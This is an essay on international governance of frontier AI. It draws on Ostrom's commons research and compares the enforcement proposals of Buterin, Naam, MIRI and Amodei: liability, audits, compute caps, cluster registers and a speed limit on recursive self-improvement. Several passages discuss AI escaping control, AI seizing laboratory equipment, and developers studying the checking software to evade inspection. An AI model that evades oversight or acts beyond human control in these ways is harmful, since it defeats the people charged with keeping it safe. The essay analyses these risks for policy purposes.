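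The hardest feature to apply to AI is having monitors answer to the people they monitor. In Valencia, the farmers who chose the syndic were also the people who suffered if he ignored a theft. A dangerous AI model would mostly harm people who don't develop AI, while the developers might all prefer a lenient inspector. Inspectors who answered only to developers would be captured from the start, so the public would need the power to dismiss them too. Rival developers would still be useful monitors, because a company that obeys the limit has a reason to report one that doesn't. An international panel could also copy the Valencian court and exclude a country's regulator from cases about its own companies.

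The low fines worked because most farmers were willing to obey as long as they thought the others were obeying. A fine of a few pennies reminded the offender that people were watching, without making an enemy of someone who had broken the rules once in a dry week. Penalties that start this low would suit checks on training runs, which an honest developer can fail by accident. They would be much less use against a developer that had secretly trained a model that was a hundred times over the ceiling, since its first offence could do the harm the ceiling was meant to prevent.

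Spanish irrigation also offers a precedent for local rules within a shared limit. Farmers in Murcia got a fixed amount of time at the canal instead of as much water as they needed, and farmers in Alicante could buy and sell their time. None of these rules increased the amount of water in the river. Countries that had agreed on a total amount of compute could likewise each divide their portion by auction, permit or lottery.

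A cap on the size of a single training run leaves countries less freedom to set their own rules. If nine countries set the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP and a tenth sets it at 10²⁷, a company can train in the tenth, so the real limit is 10²⁷. Countries could therefore set caps below a shared ceiling but not above it. They would also need a workable way to change the ceiling. Ostrom found that Swiss villages that required unanimity adapted more slowly when labour became expensive, and a ceiling that could be changed only with every rival power's approval could become outdated in the same way.

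The right to organise matters because outsiders can undo a local agreement, as they did in Mawelle. AI companies that agreed among themselves to train smaller models might break competition law, which forbids many such agreements because companies can use them to exploit customers. A government could allow the agreement if its terms were public and small developers could join on equal terms. The government could also accept the checks that open training networks already run on their participants, and test only whether those checks work.

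*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that people already govern some AI in common. But running a shared system is easier than forbidding a dangerous one. A Valencian farmer who obeyed the rules got water in return, whereas a developer that obeys a training limit gives up a model it wanted to build and gets only the assurance that others have done the same.

The people in Ostrom's successful cases also differed little in wealth and skill, and expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. AI companies differ enormously in size, and some expect the next few years to determine who leads the field. In this respect they are more like the fishers of Bodrum in Turkey, another of the failures she studied, where operators of small boats, trawlers and charter boats competed for the same fish and could not agree on rules.

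### Governance with many centres

Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband, had helped develop a more general version of the argument. Reformers in the 1950s complained that American metropolitan areas had too many overlapping governments, and called the result "organized chaos". They wanted one dominant authority, which some people nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that overlapping governments might work well. They called the arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

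The centres form a system to the extent that they take one another into account, by competing, making contracts or using a central means of settling disputes. Polycentric governance can therefore include a court that stands above the centres, as long as no single authority decides everything. McGinnis stresses that, according to the inventors of polycentric governance, nobody can presume an orderly outcome. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, note that people often assume this form of governance is effective, and point to gaps in the research on how such systems change over time.

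Policing provides some evidence in favour of rule-making by many centres. In studies of American metropolitan areas, Elinor Ostrom's group never found a large department that gave citizens better direct service than the smaller ones nearby. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) extended the argument to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and households should not wait for a treaty before cutting emissions. Many cuts are worth their cost for the lower heating bills or cleaner air alone, and more than 1,000 American mayors had already promised to reduce emissions.

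She still thought a treaty was necessary, and she listed how separate efforts go wrong. A factory may move to a country with weaker rules, and so might a training run. Some inspectors had little relevant knowledge and spent only a few hours on each project. Some companies appear to have produced a harmful waste gas mainly to be paid for destroying it, because the payments were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerants they sold.

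### When one breach is enough

Emission cuts add up, so a city that cuts its emissions helps a little even if its neighbour does nothing. Other kinds of protection work differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways in which the efforts of separate people, x₁ to xₙ, can produce a shared benefit X:

Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ

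Best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

A sea wall around a low island is a weakest-link case. If each landowner builds the stretch along his own shore, the sea comes in at the lowest point and floods everyone, however high the other stretches are. The economist Scott Barrett uses smallpox eradication as an example among countries. As long as the disease survived in one country, every other country had to keep guarding against it.

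A pasture or a canal can survive some cheating. Castellón's irrigation system lasted despite about 200 recorded thefts a year. If developers carried out 1,000 large training runs a year and were as law-abiding as Castellón's farmers, about eight of those runs would break the limit. That might be tolerable if each one made a dangerous model slightly more likely, but not if any one of them could produce an AI that nobody could control.

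Ostrom knew that some rules need complete obedience. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, one farmer who broke a dike to steal water could have badly harmed the others. All the adult men, including the official guards, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over, watching one another instead of relying on small fines.

Suppose ten independent centres each enforce a limit on AI, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach is:

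P = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Over ten years, the risk for the whole group rises to about 87 per cent. Cutting the group's yearly risk to 2 per cent would require each centre to be about ten times as reliable, with one serious breach in roughly 500 years.

The best argument for a central body is the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2019. He argued that if technology ever allowed a few people to destroy civilisation, preventing it would probably take much stronger policing and global governance. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict their deployment.

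Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people leave the work to others least often in weakest-link problems, where the smallest contribution decides the result. A landowner who neglects his part of the sea wall floods his own house. But this incentive disappears if a country doesn't believe in the danger, or thinks it can gain a lead by letting a developer cheat. A country may also want to enforce the limit but lack inspectors. Richer countries could pay for them, as they helped to pay for smallpox vaccination elsewhere. In a weakest-link problem, this would protect the richer countries more than another inspector at home would.

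### When a central body fails

A central body with the same 2 per cent risk looks much safer than ten separate centres, but when it fails, it fails everywhere. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. In the table below, each of the ten centres covers a tenth of the world and their failures are independent:

| Kind of harm | Ten centres | One central body |
|---|---|---|
| One failure anywhere is enough for disaster | 18% chance a year | 2% chance a year |
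| The damage stays where the failure happened | 2% of the world affected in an average year | 2% of the world affected in an average year |
| Disaster requires most of the world's enforcement to fail | About 1 in 80 million a year | 2% chance a year |

An uncontrollable AI belongs in the top row, and the fear of one is a good reason to have a single ceiling. Fraud or a badly tested medical model usually does more limited damage, as in the middle row, so countries can reasonably make their own rules and learn from each other's mistakes. The hardliners fear that the limit itself could be used to impose worldwide tyranny. That belongs in the bottom row, because somebody would have to capture most of the centres, so their fear is a good reason to have many of them.

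Rule-making by many centres can be compatible with verifiable limits on dangerous AI if the centres share one ceiling and check each other's work, using inspections of the kind that researchers have designed for rival states. If each of the other nine centres has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a breach and getting it stopped in time, the chance that all nine fail is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. The yearly risk of a successful breach then falls from 18 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If each had a 23 per cent chance, the ten centres would be slightly safer than the central body. The risk would remain at 18 per cent if the centres could not inspect one another and act on what they found.

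A central body might also fail to reach 2 per cent because it was bad at its job, even if nobody captured it. In California, the Mojave Water Agency tried to settle water rights for a desert region with about fifteen separate groundwater basins as though they were one. Its lawsuit, which began in 1966, set large users against small ones, and the agency suspended it in 1974. When Ostrom wrote, nobody had limited the pumping. Around Los Angeles, by contrast, water users had negotiated limits basin by basin, with help from the courts and a mix of public and private bodies.

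The most doubtful assumption in the table is that the centres fail independently. If all ten used the same checking software, a developer that found one flaw could get past every centre, making them no more useful than a single body. The same trick could not have worked on farmers in all of Valencia, Murcia and Alicante, because they had different rules. Centres that shared a ceiling could get some of the same protection by using software and inspectors from different suppliers.

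## The least enforcement each side would accept

Centres that share a ceiling still have to agree on how to enforce it, and the people whose consent they need disagree about how dangerous AI is and how far to trust governments. Their positions are easier to compare on a ladder that runs from the least power over developers to the most:

1. Courts make somebody pay after an AI has caused harm.
2. Developers disclose the risks of their models and let outsiders audit them.
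3. Developers prove how much compute a declared training run used.
4. Owners of large groups of chips register them and admit inspectors.
5. An authority holds a standby power to cut the available compute.
6. A standing cap forbids training above a fixed size.
7. The controls extend to consumer hardware.

The order is rough. An auditor who reads a company's code, for example, may learn more than an inspector who only counts its chips.

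### Buterin's liability rules

Buterin would start with the weakest form of enforcement, legal liability. People harmed by an AI could sue its user first. The user decides exactly how to use the AI, while the way a developer builds a model often has little to do with what people later do with it. Users who might have to pay damages would want AI that keeps responding to their intentions, like a powered suit that its wearer steers. They would be less interested in AI that acts independently, which Buterin considers the most likely to go rogue.

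He also wants to avoid the side effects of holding developers liable. A developer afraid of lawsuits might keep its code secret, demand identity documents, monitor its customers or refuse to serve whole regions. It has less reason to do this if liability falls mainly on the user.

The usual objection is that many users could not pay for a catastrophe. A person has a financial reason to take a precaution only if:

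r × min(H, W) > c

Here r is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm, H is the cost of the harm, W is the most the person can lose, and c is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a $1 million precaution would make a $10 billion disaster one percentage point less likely. It would be worth $100 million to society, but only $1,000 to a user with $100,000 to lose.

Buterin thinks people overstate this problem, because the average customer of an AI company is rich enough to be worth suing, and companies would have to offer such customers safe products. But he accepts that someone with enough money to pay damages must have a reason to take care, so he would extend liability to developers and to deployers, who offer AI as a service. He describes this as a tax on control, because a company that keeps control of its model must use some of that control to prevent harm. Extending liability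 in this way would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can run without a deployer. He considers this gap manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed.

Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and made a virus, the laboratory would have to pay too. This would give everyone with dangerous equipment a reason to secure it, which is the kind of defence d/acc is meant to encourage, though it sounds harsh on the victim of a break-in. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, since small innovators need to be able to work without fear of lawsuits.

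Liability fits decentralist values because it relies on many existing courts and nobody needs permission to train a model. It also adapts to new technology better than a rule about training costs. Buterin says liability fails against militaries and others who are above the law. It is useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would move to the standby power, in the form of his weekly-signature pause.

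### What would change an opponent's mind

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author born under a dictatorship in Egypt, thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026) argues for many competing models, including open-weight ones. Naam compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control in 1501 because it could spread evils as well as useful books. He says proposed remedies for misuse are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism.

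But he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". The words "by itself" make this a demanding test. A model that helped a terrorist build a weapon would not meet it, because the terrorist would still be necessary. The word "material" also sets no numerical threshold. Buterin would probably think the test has already been met, given his own estimate of the danger.

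Timing is the harder problem, because the first convincing evidence that a model could cause extinction by itself might be such a model, and by then a ban on training it would be too late. A standby power would suit someone with Naam's views better than a standing cap, since the authority would not use it until the evidence arrived. But he would still have to let somebody build that power before he was convinced. Agreeing that his preference would change also does not settle which controls he would then accept.

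For now, he wants people to have their AIs check one another. This would be a kind of outside audit without a central auditor, and could work alongside a legal duty to disclose serious incidents.

It is harder to tell what minimum Verdon and Lazzarin would accept. Verdon conceded in his earlier debate that banning some technologies might be right, but that does not show what evidence would persuade him to include AI. Lazzarin has argued against a pause, but he could still accept liability or audits. It would be wrong to assume that either man would reject every level of enforcement because he opposes central control, or that he shares Naam's test.

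### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt because it believes catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Someone who believes this cannot rely on penalties after the harm or tolerate even one successful violation.

The version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* published in 2026 keeps the low thresholds of the 2025 draft. With the details in the full text, they amount to these rules:

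| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so owners of so few chips could not easily break the ban. Governments would have 120 days to find larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities, and would update the register every 90 days. Developers seeking approval would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

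A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, and possibly visa bans. If these failed, other countries could take further steps to disrupt its work. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, because it would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed.

MIRI's researchers admit that a government with the power to monitor AI training and track researchers could misuse it. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a good reply if somebody is likely to build a superintelligence soon and would be able to control it. Otherwise, people would get much less in return for accepting the surveillance.

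The draft gives the United States and China a veto over each other's decisions. Other countries would have no vote unless those two admitted them to the governing council. A decentralist in one of those countries could therefore object to the agreement even if neither superpower took control of it.

MIRI would accept starting gradually, with measures to build confidence and transparency, but not as the final arrangement. An earlier version of its proposal, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against merely keeping the option to shut down AI development later, because the danger might not become clearer in time. Some politicians also want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

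### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

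The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, though they could use it for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

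An extreme example shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose a model needs 120 days to build its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the model before it. With no wait, the twentieth successor would be ready before day 240. A 14-day wait would allow nine successors in the first year, and a 90-day wait only two. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

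Checking the wait would be difficult. A record of total compute does not show which model helped with the research, so evaluators would need to see how employees used each model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that they could, because the laboratories promised evaluators full access and have not given it.

Amodei's last principle is to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which he prefers to capping compute. In June, Anthropic had proposed duties for developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei has proposed no values for the capability thresholds and would let an agency set them, giving it more discretion than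 an agency that only counted FLOP.

Hardliners can easily attack this. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also expects the leading laboratories to write rules that keep out competitors. This second objection is weaker, because Amodei's rules would exempt small companies until they approached the frontier.

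Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so a company that obeyed the new law could still be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care. Individual states could pass stricter laws. According to thezvi, he also backs the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at China. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi points out that he doesn't explain how the company would find out.

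### Where agreement ends

In the table below, Buterin represents decentralists who accept limits, Naam represents opponents of central control, MIRI represents advocates of a halt, and Amodei represents the laboratories, though none of them can speak for a whole camp. The last column probably makes the other laboratories look better than they should, because Common Dreams describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. "Unstated" means there was no clear position to go on, not a refusal.

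| Rung | Decentralists who accept limits | Opponents of central control | Advocates of a halt | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Yes, as the first choice | Unstated | Unstated | Yes, but not enough alone |
| Disclosure and outside audit | Unstated | Favour checking one another's AIs; legal duty unstated | Yes, including code and data | Yes, by law |
| Proof of declared training compute | Unstated | Unstated | Advance declaration, checked by inspectors | Unstated |
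| Register and inspection of large clusters | Possible groundwork for a pause | Unstated | Yes, above 16 H100s | Back location checks on exported chips; general register unstated |
| Standby power to cut compute | Yes, if liability is too weak | Wary of central control; extinction risk could change this | Not enough alone | Would let regulators block a model; general cut unstated |
| Standing cap on training | Propose only a temporary cut | Wary of central control; extinction risk could change this | Yes, at 10²⁴ FLOP | No, prefer capability thresholds |
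| Controls on consumer hardware | No | Unstated | Regard them as undesirable | Not proposed; rules cover only frontier companies |

The strictest measure that more than one camp supports is registering and inspecting large clusters. MIRI requires it. Buterin mentions registration and location checks as ways to make a pause possible, and suggests random inspections for his own plan, but he would want any of this only if liability were not enough. Disclosure and audit have firmer support, because both MIRI and Amodei would make them compulsory.

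The four camps' agreement does not extend to the standby power, although three of them would let somebody stop dangerous work. Buterin would stop most industrial computing simultaneously so that nobody could favour some developers over others. Amodei would let regulators judge each model separately, which would allow such favouritism. MIRI would forbid large training runs from the start because it doesn't trust anyone to recognise the danger in time. A compromise would therefore have to settle how much discretion the authority has, as well as how much power.

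### Conditions for consent

Buterin wants the option of a pause lasting one or two years. MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. Finke (2026) says in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when states relax their limits. A fixed end date leaves little to argue about, but the limit may expire while the danger remains. Keeping the limit until a condition is met can reduce that risk, though it lets whoever judges the condition prolong the limit.

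Under MIRI's draft, the director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Decentralists could ask for the whole cap to lapse in a similar way every few years unless both countries renewed it. Advocates of a halt would have good reason to refuse, because either country could then end the cap by doing nothing.

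A treaty can apply the same limits to militaries more easily than a law for companies can. MIRI's draft treaty forbids both governments and the companies under their jurisdiction from training above the threshold. But it allows exceptions for work that the director-general considers safe, if neither superpower objects, so the two superpowers could still agree to exempt each other. Amodei's principles apply to frontier companies, so a law based on them might not cover a model that an army trained itself. Buterin's pause would cover any army whose chips contained the control.

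Published source code could mean either the developer's code or the software that checks it. MIRI's inspectors would see developers' code under supervision and could not take it away, while Amodei's evaluators would see it inside the company. Neither arrangement would let the public check the inspectors or evaluators. Decentralists should instead ask for the checking software to be published. This would not reveal any model, but some developers might study the software to find ways around the checks.

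The condition closest to common ground is that the controls should spare consumer devices. Buterin designed his pause to exclude them, and MIRI calls monitoring consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable". But better algorithms make this promise harder to keep. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering the same capabilities, the size at which inspectors start to monitor a group of chips would have to fall just as fast:

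S(t) = 16 / 3ᵗ

S is the size in H100s and t is the time in years. The size would fall below one H100 after about two and a half years and to a fifth of an H100 after four, roughly the power of today's best gaming cards.

MIRI would prevent this by restricting research, which means monitoring what scientists work on. Decentralists who also reject that could start with a much higher limit, though it would allow more dangerous models from the beginning. They could also keep the limit in place for only a short time, since after two years the monitoring threshold would still be about 1.8 H100s, too high to affect an ordinary home computer.
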